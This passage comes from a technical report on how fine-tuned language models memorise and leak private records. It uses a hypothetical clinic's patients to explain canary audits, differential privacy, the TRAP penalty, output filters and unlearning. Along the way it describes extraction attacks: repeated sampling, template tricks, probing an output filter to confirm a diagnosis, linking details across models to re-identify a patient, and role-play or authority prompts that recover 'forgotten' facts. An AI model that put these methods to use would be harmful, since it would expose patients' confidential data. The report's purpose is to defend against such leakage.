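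With the search tool on, models that kept the conversation history disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as many details as models that started each turn without it. For the largest model, the average rose from 0.33 to 1.16 details per conversation. Keeping only the previous turn had about the same effect as keeping the whole history. Without the search tool, the effect of history varied between models, and one model disclosed fewer details when it kept its history.

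When Khaderi and colleagues removed the addresses that a model could have guessed from words in its input or reply, the ratio was still 3.6 to 4.4. An audit in which each question is asked in a fresh session could therefore underestimate how much a long exchange between two agents reveals.

Findings about what happens to a detail after it leaves the model should also apply to secrets in the weights. Once the clinic's model has written Varga's diagnosis in a message, other agents can forward, store or combine it like text from a document. The clinic's messages and logs will therefore probably contain more private details than its final answers, and agents that communicate directly with the model will probably receive more of them than distant agents.

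Findings about how easily a secret leaks from a prompt may not carry over to memorised training data. A model with a document in its prompt can copy it on request, while a model that has memorised a record may produce it once in a thousand attempts, or only after particular opening words. Leakage from the weights might therefore continue long after the fourth round. Distance between agents might also matter more, because each agent that relays a question may reword it and lose the opening words that would trigger the record.

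The riskiest kinds of detail may differ too. Official identifiers hardly leaked in *Topology Matters*, perhaps because safety training discourages models from repeating them, but a model has to memorise unpredictable numbers during fine-tuning. Defences like those in the Patil study would also be harder to apply, because an agent can check what a data table holds, but nobody can give it a complete list of what it has memorised.

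### A team test for the clinic

The clinic can fill this gap for its own system with canaries stored only in the model's weights. Before training, the auditor invents 200 patients and gives each a random four-digit code. The auditor picks 100 at random, adds their notes and summaries to the training data, and keeps the other 100 as matched controls. Each code should appear in the patient's summary but not in the notes, because a model that can copy a code from its prompt may never memorise it.

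Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the other canaries in the training data affect how strongly a model memorises a code. When the clinic compares two versions of its model, it should therefore train both with the same set of canaries and the same number of copies of each.

After training, the auditor searches every prompt, file, document index and memory store for the 200 codes and removes any copies. The agents then work on ordinary tasks about the invented patients, such as checking a claim or moving an appointment. In some runs, the auditor tells one agent to look for the codes. The auditor tests four arrangements with the same tasks, settings and number of attempts.

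| Arrangement | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The team with the fine-tuned model | Everything the team discloses |
| The same team with the base model | What the team can guess or find outside the fine-tuned weights |
| The same team with a model fine-tuned on the clinic's data without the canaries | How fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour when it has no canaries to recall |
| The fine-tuned model alone, with the same questions | What an outsider could extract without the team |

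The third arrangement is necessary because fine-tuning can make a model more likely to disclose information from its context inappropriately. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on harmless conversations, then tested how accurately they identified when sharing information was appropriate. Accuracy fell by 20% to 24% after training on emotional conversations and by 17% to 19% after training on customer support. The models' scores on general safety and ability hardly fell. If the clinic's fine-tuned team discloses more about real patients than the base team does, the extra details may come from files or messages rather than the weights.

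Suppose the team discloses the correct codes of 14 trained patients and none of the controls. If there are 10,000 possible codes and the team makes one guess in each of 30 exchanges per patient, chance would produce about 0.3 correct codes per 100 patients, so nearly all of the 14 must come from the weights. If the team also names the correct diagnosis for 40 trained patients and 33 controls, training accounts for only about seven of the 40. When the model answers a question about one patient with another patient's code, the auditor should log a leak of the second patient's record.

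To find the source and channel of each leak, the auditor needs a log of every message, tool call, memory entry and retrieved document, with the full input the sender had at that moment. *Who Remembers What?* similarly follows planted facts into the record of an agent's work, then into the user's memory store and then into other users' stores. The log for one canary patient might look like this.

| Sender and recipient | Channel | Was the code in the sender's input? | Finding |
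|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's model to research agent | Message | No | A leak from the weights |
| Research agent to shared memory | Memory entry | Yes | A copy |
| Shared memory to booking agent | Retrieved text | Yes | The copy reaches a second agent with no right to it |
| Booking agent to clinic | Final answer, without the code | Yes | No leak in this channel |

In the first row, the clinic's model produced the code although its input didn't contain it, which points to the weights as the source. The auditor still needs the controls to rule out a correct guess, which would look the same in the log. A check of only the final answer would miss the leak in the last row, where two agents now have the code.

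Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret hidden, with it visible, and with a different secret in its place. In a team of agents, the auditor can put a false code for a patient from the training data in a file that one agent reads. The team is copying from the file if it repeats the false code, and recalling from the weights if it gives the original. In the main runs, the codes must stay hidden from all the agents.

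### From one exchange to thirty

Suppose the clinic's model discloses a patient's code in 2% of exchanges. If 30 exchanges are independent, the chance of at least one disclosure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{30} = 1 - 0.545 = 0.455$$

or about 45%. A risk that looks small in a test of single questions can therefore become substantial in an afternoon of routine messages between agents.

The exchanges may not be independent, though, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The 2% might be an average over patients, with the model always disclosing the codes of 2% of them and never those of the rest. Thirty exchanges would then expose the same 2% as one. Repeating an identical question also reveals nothing new if the model always chooses its most probable answer.

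Earlier replies can also change the chance of disclosure in each exchange. If they raised it from 2% to 8% from the second exchange onwards, the chance of at least one disclosure in 30 exchanges would be about 91%. If it instead stayed at 2% for four exchanges and then fell to zero, as in the plateau that the *Topology Matters* study found, the chance of at least one disclosure would be about 8%. Shared memory also makes exchanges dependent on one another, because one disclosure can supply the code to every later exchange.

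The auditor should measure the risk over complete runs of the length the clinic expects in practice. If 300 independent runs about the same patient produce no disclosure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the chance of disclosure per run is below 1%. The runs are independent only if the auditor clears the conversation history and shared memory between them and varies the random seed. The auditor should also do a second set of runs without clearing the shared memory, because the deployed agents will keep it.

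### When each agent has part of a record

The clinic might train separate models, each on only part of a patient's record. For example, a booking model might train on names and appointment dates, a billing model on names and ages, and a research model on notes without names. If all three memorise their part of Varga's record, an agent that can query them could link her identity to her diagnosis.

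The agent learns from the research model that a woman aged 61 with type 2 diabetes visited on 14 March. It learns from the booking model that Varga was one of 20 patients that day, and from the billing model that she is 61. If one in 100 of the clinic's patients is a woman of that age, the chance that none of the other 19 visitors fits that description is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%. The agent can then link the diagnosis to Varga, although no model was trained on both her name and her illness.

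*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tests this ability in language-model agents, using clues that don't identify anyone on their own. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of a medical agent that consults outside specialist agents, counts how many people in a patient registry still match what the agent has disclosed. In one case, the agent described the patient only as an older adult, and 22,799 patients still matched. The clinic's auditor could recalculate this number after every message. The count might fall from 5,000 patients to 50 when the team reveals a woman's age, and to one when it adds the date of her visit.

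The auditor should log the separate details as well as the final identification, because if the clinic checked only for complete identifications, it could miss a team that had disclosed every detail but not yet combined them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, record both for agent memory, using 288 invented cases in which several sessions together reveal a sensitive fact that no single session does. They check which details each memory system stores and retrieves, and separately whether the final answer links the complete fact to the person.

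The attacker in the Patil study read the parts from tables, which is more reliable than recovering them from weights. If each of three models independently gives the right detail 30% of the time, asking each one once yields all three details only 2.7% of the time. Asking repeatedly would improve the odds but also produce wrong details, and the agent may be unable to tell which are right. It could then attribute another patient's diagnosis to Varga, which might harm her as much as a correct disclosure.

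The auditor can test for this by splitting the records of 200 invented patients among the three models' training sets. For 100 of the patients, chosen at random, the auditor leaves out one part of the record. If the team correctly identifies 20 of the patients with complete records and four of the others, about 16 of the 20 identifications depend on the models having memorised every part of the record.

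## Reducing memorisation during training

The clinic can reduce memorisation by changing the data before training or by changing how the model learns from it. Each method below protects against a different part of the risk, so a careful team will combine several.

### Changing the data

The clinic can leave the riskiest records out of training so that the model can't memorise them, and a ranking such as the one by Borkar and colleagues can help find long passages worth dropping. Removing Ines Varga's note does not protect her, though, if a relative's note also mentions her diabetes. Leaving out every unusual case would also make the model worse at the cases where doctors most need help.

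More often, the clinic needs the record but not the identifiers in it. Insurance and telephone numbers follow fixed patterns, so a simple program can find most of them. Names are harder to find. Szep and colleagues combined pattern matching, a language model and manual checks to label the personal details in the Munich discharge letters. A process that catches 99% of the 100,000 identifiers in a set of 5,000 notes still misses 1,000. The clinic must also replace each identifier in both the note and the summary, because a model can't copy a name that appears only in the summary and has to memorise it instead. A patient may still be recognisable from her age, a rare disease and the date of a visit.

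Removing duplicates greatly reduces memorisation. In one experiment, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers, varying how often they appeared. The model reproduced none of them when they appeared once, 36% when they appeared five times and 90% when they appeared ten times. But deduplication software compares texts rather than people, so if Varga's diagnosis appeared in twelve differently worded letters, the software would keep all twelve. The clinic should therefore also limit the number of notes per patient. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction* (2026) adds that deduplication has no formal guarantee, and that new attacks increasingly get around such defences.

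### Choosing the loss and when to stop

Excluding the notes from the training loss protects most of their wording, but it does not protect anything the summaries repeat or the link between a name and a diagnosis.

Stopping training at the lowest validation loss avoids the memorisation that longer training would add, but the model has usually memorised some of the data by then. In the TRAP study by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, memorisation of the job applicants' details stayed flat until the validation minimum, while memorisation of personal details in the student essays rose from the start. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) also found a lot of memorisation before the minimum. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters, on up to 5,000 examples per dataset, and counted an example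 as memorised if the model completed 20 tokens of it exactly.

Another proposed stopping rule uses partial copying as a warning, because it tends to come before exact copying. After each pass over the training data, developers prompt the model with the openings of training examples and measure the share of four- to six-token runs that its output has in common with the true continuations. They stop training once the average share passes 20%.

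They compared this rule with two changes to the loss. Goldfish loss, an earlier method, leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the loss, so the model never learns a passage as one unbroken sequence. Their own method penalises the model for becoming much more confident than the base model about short runs of tokens. These are the averages for six of the models.

| Method | Examples memorised | Loss of task performance |
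|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 18.4% | – |
| Stopping rule | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Penalty on short runs | 5.4% | 5.0% |

Slack and Al Moubayed's headline reduction of up to 40% compares the penalty with the stopping rule. Compared with no mitigation, the penalty reduced memorisation by about 70%. Both percentages cover only training text, so they include some stock phrases that a model could complete without memorising them.

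Goldfish loss is less suitable for short secrets. If it leaves out one token in four, it still includes every token of a three-token diagnosis about 42% of the time. In the TRAP study's tests on short secrets, it helped much less than it did here.

### Differential privacy and one step of DP-SGD

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if

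$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and every set *S* of possible trained models. A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The number *δ* (delta) is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001.

For example, let *S* contain every model that answers "type 2 diabetes" when asked about Varga. Suppose training without her note produces such a model 0.1% of the time. At *ε* = 5, *e*⁵ is about 148, so training with her note can produce one at most 14.8% of the time, plus *δ*. At *ε* = 1, the limit is about 0.27%, plus *δ*.

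DP-SGD achieves this by changing each training step.

1. The program picks a random batch of notes, say 64.
2. It computes a separate gradient, which is a list of numbers, for each note.
3. It shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, *C*, which is called clipping. With *C* = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays the same.
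4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise to every number in the sum. The typical size of the noise is a chosen multiple of *C*.
5. It divides the result by 64 and updates the weights.

Adding or removing Varga's note changes the sum by a vector of length at most 1, and the noise makes that change hard to detect. The program tracks the privacy loss from each step and calculates *ε* for the whole run. More noise lowers *ε*, and more steps raise it. Clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee, because without noise the sum could still reveal whether her note was included.

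The noise is the same size for any batch, so it has less effect when the batch contains more notes. In one of the TRAP study's tests at *ε* = 64, increasing the batch from 256 to 1,024 examples reduced the loss on new records from 0.23 to 0.05.

### What the guarantee means for extraction

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, work out what differential privacy implies for an attacker who wants to recover a secret. Let *κ* (kappa) be the chance that the attacker's guesses would include the secret without any help from the model. Then

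$$\text{chance of extraction} \le e^{\varepsilon} \kappa + \delta$$

The limit applies no matter how many prompts the attacker sends or how cleverly each one builds on the last. Only the number of final guesses counts. The limit therefore suits the clinic, where an agent might send thousands of queries.

Suppose the clinic trains with *ε* = 5 and *δ* = 0.00001. For a random four-digit code and one guess, *κ* is 1 in 10,000, so the chance of extraction is at most 1.5%. With ten guesses, it is at most 15%. For a random nine-digit insurance number and one guess, the limit is about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from *δ*. But if one patient in ten has type 2 diabetes, *κ* is 0.1 and the formula gives a limit above 100%. A second version of the bound, for *δ* = 0, gives 99.4%, which is also too high to be useful.

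The guarantee therefore protects details that are hard to guess, and at *ε* = 5 it does little for a common diagnosis. It also permits strong memorisation. Che and colleagues show that, when *δ* = 0, one record can raise any score between 0 and 1 by at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

on average. The score could be the probability that the model gives to Varga's diagnosis. The limit is 0.46 at *ε* = 1 but 0.987 at *ε* = 5.

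These are worst cases. Che and colleagues construct an artificial procedure that reaches the extraction bound, so no tighter bound can hold for every differentially private procedure. DP-SGD may leak much less in practice. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a model trained with a theoretical *ε* of 4 and measured leakage equivalent to an *ε* of about 1. Such an audit gives only a lower bound on leakage, so a better attack might have found more.

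### When one person appears in many records

The usual differential privacy guarantee covers a single record, but the clinic wants to protect each patient, who may have several. If Varga has two notes, removing her from the data means removing both, and *ε* doubles from 5 to 10. With *k* notes, *ε* is 5*k*.

At fifty notes, *ε* is 250. Even with *δ* = 0, keeping the chance of extraction below 1% would require a secret as hard to guess as a random number with about 111 digits. No detail in a medical record is that unpredictable, so the formal guarantee gives this patient no useful protection. When *δ* is not zero, the guarantee fails at far fewer notes, because *δ* grows too. If *ε* = 5 and *δ* = 0.00001 for one note, the standard conversion gives a *δ* of about 0.22 at three notes and more than 1 at four.

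*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) evaluates two ways to protect each person equally. The first limits how many records a person can contribute and sets a stricter *ε* per record to compensate. The second clips each person's combined contribution at every training step, so someone with fifty records has no more influence than someone with one.

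Google's VaultGemma shows how much the unit of protection matters. Google trained this 1-billion-parameter model from scratch with DP-SGD, tested about a million training passages and found none memorised. Most passages in such a sample probably appear only once. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained without differential privacy. These completions don't break VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, which covers single sequences. The 7.6% may overestimate memorisation, because VaultGemma's training data isn't public and the test had no unseen passages for comparison.

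### The repetition study

The main experiment in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares ordinary training, clipping without noise, and DP-SGD at *ε* = 5. The team trained four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with LoRA, running each three times with different random seeds and making three passes over the data in each run. The 75,000 ordinary examples covered three tasks: sorting news by topic, judging how two sentences relate, and listing the personal details in a text.

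The team added 800 canaries to these, each an email address or phone number that the model had to supply after a passage of text. The prompt didn't contain the detail, so the model couldn't copy it, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that models memorise such secrets most readily. Each canary appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. Another 1,000 canaries served as controls. The attacker knew the passage before each detail and succeeded if the model's answer contained the detail. The table gives the lowest number of repetitions tested at which the attacker extracted at least half the canaries.

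| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | None extracted |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | None extracted |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | None extracted |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached | Not reached | None extracted |

Clipping did not reliably reduce extraction. At 20 repetitions, it reduced extraction from Llama from 94.7% to 38.7%, but at 50 repetitions the attacker extracted every canary with or without it. For Gemma 3 at 50 repetitions, clipping raised extraction from 61.7% to 83.3%. Extraction from VaultGemma was about 45% with and without clipping. Its private pretraining did not guarantee privacy for data added later.

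With DP-SGD, the attacker extracted no canaries in 9,600 tests, which covered 800 canaries, four models and three seeds. Drawing ten random samples per canary also recovered none. This is strong evidence of protection, but it doesn't rule out extraction. Each model had only 80 different canaries at 50 repetitions, so seeing no extractions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.7%. DP-SGD also gives no useful formal guarantee at that repetition, so the protection has only been shown empirically.

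DP-SGD also made every model worse at its tasks. Each cell gives the score after ordinary training, then after DP-SGD.

| Model | News topics | Sentence pairs | Personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9%, 77.8% | 78.8%, 47.4% | 98.9%, 78.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1%, 83.3% | 86.5%, 73.8% | 99.3%, 82.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6%, 74.7% | 74.6%, 58.0% | 96.7%, 74.5% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7%, 47.8% | 54.1%, 32.4% | 96.5%, 63.4% |

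The first two columns show accuracy. The third shows an F1 score, which combines the share of details the model found with the share of its answers that were right. The sentence task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's 32.4% is no better than guessing.

These models might have leaked nothing partly because they learned so little. The team used the same learning rate and number of passes for all three kinds of training, which may not suit DP-SGD. A second set of runs helps to settle this, because the team chose each model's settings based on its task performance. In these runs, Gemma 2 scored 79.2% on sentence pairs with DP-SGD and 87.2% with ordinary training. On personal details, it scored 96.2% with DP-SGD and 99.5% with ordinary training. The attacker still extracted nothing at any repetition level tested. Llama and VaultGemma again lost more than 20 percentage points on sentence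 pairs. Changing *ε* from 3 to 8 made little difference to leakage or performance.

The second set of runs also undermines the ranking of models in the first table. After ordinary training with the chosen settings, the attacker extracted 69% of Llama's canaries at ten repetitions and 94% to 96% of those in each of the other three models. Gemma 3 and VaultGemma had looked more resistant mainly because the matched settings trained them less effectively. Gemma 3 even leaked about 30% of the canaries that appeared only once, although this varied widely between seeds. A clinic therefore can't assume that a number of repetitions that was safe in someone else's training run will be safe in its own.

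The team then checked whether privacy scores could predict which canaries would be extracted. In the main experiment's ordinary and clipped runs, the attacker extracted 3,613 of 19,200 canaries. The model's loss on a canary predicted extraction with an AUC of 0.69, and exposure predicted it about as well. The window-based membership test by Chen and colleagues reached only 0.54, barely better than chance, although in the second set of runs it separated training canaries from controls with an AUC above 0.96 for three of the models. A clinic that used membership scores to decide which records to remove would miss many of those most at risk of extraction.

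### The TRAP penalty

DP-SGD clips every record's gradient to the same limit and adds the same noise, whether the model is learning a general medical pattern or one patient's phone number. TRAP, a penalty from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, is meant to distinguish these two kinds of learning. It uses target reference advantage (TRA), which compares the model with a reference model trained on the other half of the data.

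The team first trains the reference model in the ordinary way and freezes it. It then trains the target model on the other half with this loss for each token:

$$-\log P_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + w \cdot \max(0,\ \text{TRA}_t - c)$$

The first part is the ordinary loss. The second part, weighted by *w*, applies only when the target's advantage over the reference exceeds a threshold *c*. The method does not require labels for sensitive tokens.

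Above the threshold, the penalty adds *w* log *P* to a loss of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the target model assigns to the token. The terms that depend on the target's weights sum to −(1 − *w*) log *P*, so the token's ordinary gradient is multiplied by 1 − *w*. The gradient is halved if *w* is 0.5, zero if *w* is 1, and reversed if *w* is 2, in which case training lowers the token's probability.

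In the clinic example, "diabetes" had a TRA of 3.00 after Varga's name. With *c* = 0.05 and *w* = 2, training would lower the target's probability for it until it was close to the reference's. "Mellitus" had a TRA of 0.01, so the model would keep learning it normally. If every token of a three-token diagnosis stays within the threshold, the target assigns the whole diagnosis at most *e*^0.15, or 1.16, times the reference's probability.

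The clinic must split the data by patient here too. Otherwise both models could learn the same patient's diagnosis, and the penalty would never apply to it. When the team used the base model as the reference, the penalty applied to everything the target learned from the task, and the target became less useful while its memorisation stayed high.

### How TRAP compares with other defences

The team compared TRAP with DP-SGD, a DP-SGD variant and about a dozen other methods, including LoRA, clipping and Goldfish loss, on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured leakage as the highest of four membership scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of training secrets from new ones. They measured usefulness as the loss on new records.

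Two of the tests are close to the clinic's problem. In one, the model learned to diagnose real cases, and the secret was the link between each patient identifier and its diagnosis. In the other, 20 random numbers were mixed into 2,000 ordinary job applications. Without a defence, the losses on new records were 2.28 and 1.62 for the two diagnosis models and 0.012 for the model trained on the mixture. Each cell below gives the loss, then the leakage, for the setting with the lowest loss among those that reduced leakage to 0.30 or less. No clipping setting reduced leakage that far, so the clipping row gives the lowest leakage it reached.

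| Defence | Diagnoses, Pythia 1B | Diagnoses, Llama 3.1 8B | Rare numbers, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only | 2.29, 0.88 | 1.63, 0.55 | 0.014, 0.80 |
| LoRA | 3.11, 0.24 | 2.91, 0.20 | 0.008, 0.25 |
| Differentially private training | 3.93, 0.18 | 2.95, 0.22 | 0.050, 0.14 |
| TRAP | 2.92, 0.24 | 1.71, 0.30 | 0.014, 0.14 |

TRAP's clearest advantage is on the 8-billion-parameter model, but that result comes from a single training run. A loss of 1.62 corresponds to a typical probability of about 20% for each correct token. TRAP reduced this to 18%, while LoRA and differential privacy reduced it to about 5%. On the smaller diagnosis model, TRAP was only slightly better than LoRA. On the rare numbers, LoRA alone had a lower loss than TRAP alone, and its leakage was within the range chance could produce with 20 secrets. Combining LoRA and TRAP gave a loss of 0.008 and leakage of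 0.14.

The diagnosis test puts differential privacy at a disadvantage because the model trained on only 20 cases, and a model can learn very little from 20 records when the influence of each one is hidden. The essays are a fairer test, with 3,268 training documents. Without a defence, fine-tuning on the essays lowered the smallest model's loss from 3.9 to about 3.5, with leakage of 0.71. Differential privacy with *ε* = 8 reduced leakage to 0.17, but its loss of 3.73 kept less than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. TRAP kept nearly all of it, with a loss of 3.52 and similar leakage of 0.16. LoRA also did well, with a loss of 3.36 and leakage of 0.21.

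The evaluation measured membership scores rather than text that an attacker recovered. Some of the strongest TRAP settings overcorrected, making training secrets less probable than unseen ones. An attacker who knew this could look for unusually improbable details. The evaluation counted such cases as leakage, but did not test an attacker who trains their own models to imitate the defence.

### A proof or a measured reduction

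The guarantee from differential privacy covers attacks nobody has invented yet. It still holds if the attacker has the weights, trains the model further or builds a student model from its outputs, as long as they don't use the clinic's records again. A reduction in memorisation that has only been measured may not hold in any of these cases. For instance, TRAP's limit on a three-token diagnosis applies only to the prompts the team checks and to the final version of the target. The guarantee also suits the EDPB's draft guidance on anonymisation, which suggests comparing results with and without a person's records.

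At *ε* = 5, differential privacy's formal guarantee leaves common diagnoses almost unprotected, and it weakens quickly for patients with several notes. It also depends on a correct implementation and the right unit of protection. Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the number of outputs matching a name anywhere in the hospital letters by over 60%, more than any other method they tried. But it often needed larger batches and longer training, and results varied substantially between runs.

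TRAP keeps more of the model's usefulness in the tests so far, but the target trains on only half the data. The clinic also has to train two models, and running the reference alongside the target increases the computation per step by up to about a third. The evidence comes from one team and mostly from small models, so differential privacy is the better choice where the clinic can accept its drawbacks.

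### A worked choice for the clinic

Suppose the clinic now wants to add follow-up visits to its data. It has 12,000 notes from 5,000 patients, and a few patients have as many as fifty each. Doctors decide in advance that at least 180 of 200 test summaries must be usable.

The clinic first deletes insurance numbers, telephone numbers and addresses from the notes and summaries, and replaces the names. It removes near-copies and keeps at most three notes per patient. Before training, the auditor adds canaries, some of them three times to match the patients with the most notes. The clinic computes the loss only on the summaries and uses LoRA with the lowest learning rate that works. It stops training when the validation loss is at its minimum, or earlier if the model starts to copy short runs of text.

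The clinic then trains one version with DP-SGD at *ε* = 2 per note and *δ* = 0.00001. For a patient with three notes, *ε* is 6 and *δ* is about 0.0006. If cleaning missed a random four-digit code in those notes, an attacker with one guess would have at most a 4.1% chance of extracting it. For a missed nine-digit insurance number, the limit would be about 0.06%. The guarantee barely limits an attacker's chance of guessing a common diagnosis, so the clinic relies on having removed the names and tests the model directly for leaked diagnoses.

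It trains a second version with TRAP and LoRA, putting 2,500 patients in each half. The auditor runs the same extraction tests on both versions, including prompts that contain patients' real names.

If 183 of the DP-SGD version's summaries are good enough, the clinic should choose that version even if 191 of the TRAP version's are, because the difference is small and a partner hospital may later ask for the weights. If only 150 of the DP-SGD version's summaries are good enough, doctors won't use it. The clinic could then choose the TRAP version, provided it passes the extraction tests, but should keep the weights to itself and let the outside agents see only text.

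## Limiting leakage after training

A model that is useful to the clinic will probably have memorised some of its training data, whichever training method the clinic chose. The clinic therefore also has to limit what outside agents can get from the finished model.

### Limiting access

Keeping the weights private is the most effective of these limits, because anyone with their own copy of the model can bypass the others.

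The clinic's service should also return text without token probabilities. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to forget private postcodes. By looking only at the model's scores for tokens relevant to a postcode, researchers recovered 97% of those postcodes.

The service should build the chat template itself, treat any special tokens in a client's message as ordinary characters, and always start the model in the assistant's turn. This blocks the empty-template sampling that Barbero and colleagues used on open models. The model still contains the memorised text, though, and in 2023 prompts sent through ChatGPT's normal interface made it emit training data.

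A cap on queries limits *n* in the repeated-sampling formula, 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Suppose each attempt has a 0.001 chance of producing the summary of Ines Varga's note, and the clinic allows each agent 100 questions about a patient per month.

| Who asks | Attempts | Chance of at least one disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for a month | 100 | 9.5% |
| Three agents that share their results, for a month | 300 | 26% |
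| The same three agents for a year | 3,600 | 97% |

The clinic should therefore count questions about a patient across all clients and over the life of the model. Keeping the chance below 1% would allow only ten questions in total, too few for a patient with regular appointments. A cap is more useful for slowing an attacker and making the attempt visible. The clinic also needs a limit on total output, because a per-patient cap doesn't catch an attacker who samples without naming anyone.

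The formula overstates the effect of repetition if *q* is an average over many records. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about invented authors and sampled up to 128 answers to each question. A single sample revealed the fact for 28.8% of questions, and at least one of 16 samples revealed it for 72.3%. If every question had the same 28.8% chance, 16 samples would have revealed more than 99% of the facts. The model reveals some facts almost immediately and others hardly ever, so a cap mainly protects the records in between.

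Sampling settings also affected leakage. With top-p, the model samples only from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*. When the team set *p* to 0.2, leakage hardly grew with the number of samples, even at a high temperature. The clinic can lock this setting with little downside, but a record that the model rates most probable will still leak on the first attempt, and rewording the question gives an attacker another chance.

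### Output filters

An output filter checks each reply before the client sees it. The simplest kind blocks any reply that shares a long run of tokens with a training record. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every verbatim copy, but training data still leaked. Small changes to the prompt's style got past the filter, and sometimes the original prompt worked unchanged.

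Newer evidence supports this. *Retracing the Past* found that near-verbatim copies are common and that models often reproduce structured text, such as factual summaries and institutional prose. The clinic's data fits that description well. Luo and colleagues cite later work that extracted large parts of copyrighted books, nearly word for word, from systems with safeguards.

Exact matching also works poorly for the clinic because its secrets are short. A filter that blocks 50-token matches misses a three-token diagnosis, while one that blocks five-token matches would block "Return if symptoms get worse" in every reply.

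A filter can instead look for personal details of any kind. A simple program can find insurance numbers by their format, but finding names and reworded diagnoses takes a trained classifier or a language-model judge, both of which make mistakes. The AgentLeak tests showed that the filter has to cover messages and memory as well as final answers.

The clinic's model can legitimately mention personal details when it summarises notes that contain them. A sensible rule would let through details that the client supplied and block any others. Khaderi and colleagues used a similar rule to count leaks but didn't test it as a filter. The rule would miss leaks through multiple-choice questions, where the client supplies ten diseases and the model picks the right one.

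A filter built from the training records can itself leak them. Suppose it blocks any reply that links a patient in the training data to their real diagnosis. The insurer's agent asks the model to repeat ten sentences, each giving Varga a different disease, and the filter blocks only the one about type 2 diabetes. This confirms both her diagnosis and her presence in the data, even if the model had memorised neither. An agent could find a four-digit code the same way in at most 10,000 attempts.

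To avoid this, the filter's decision must not depend on whether a record was in the training data. For example, the filter could stop the insurer's agent from receiving any diagnosis that the agent didn't supply, whether or not the person is a patient. The auditor can test the filter by prompting the model to repeat 100 trained canaries and 100 matched controls. If the filter blocks 96 canaries and 3 controls, anyone who can query the model can use the filter to infer whether a record was in the training data.

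### Training a model to forget

The crudest form of unlearning only raises the loss on the records that the model should forget, which can damage the rest of the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead penalises the unwanted answers relative to a reference copy of the model. Alternate preference optimisation (AltPO) also rewards plausible substitute answers, which in a clinic's model could include a false diagnosis for a patient. Representation misdirection (RMU) disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes the records.

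In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They then used four unlearning methods to remove two of these authors, or 40 questions. Microsoft Research announced the study on 30 November 2026 in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*. The next day, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* reported that the researchers had recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

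On the standard test, which compares the model with one trained only on the other authors, three of the methods scored at least 0.919 out of 1. The team then had a second language model write prompts in eight styles, such as role play or claims of authority, and revise those that failed. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and the team counted any score above 0.2 as a success.

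| Model | Average success of the attacks |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | 87.5% |
| RMU | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 75.3% |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 74.7% |
| NPO | 72.8% |

The reported 84.3% is therefore the average for the weakest method. Even prompts that simply asked for the full factual answer succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time.

These percentages probably overstate how much the models remembered. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand and disagreed with the automatic judge on three. In two of those, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. For instance, the model had said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. In the third, the judge had missed a clear disclosure.

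A bigger problem is that the study ran no attacks on a model that had not been trained on the two authors. Its main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. Other answers are much harder to explain as guesses, such as one that repeated word for word a sentence about the author's French literary prize.

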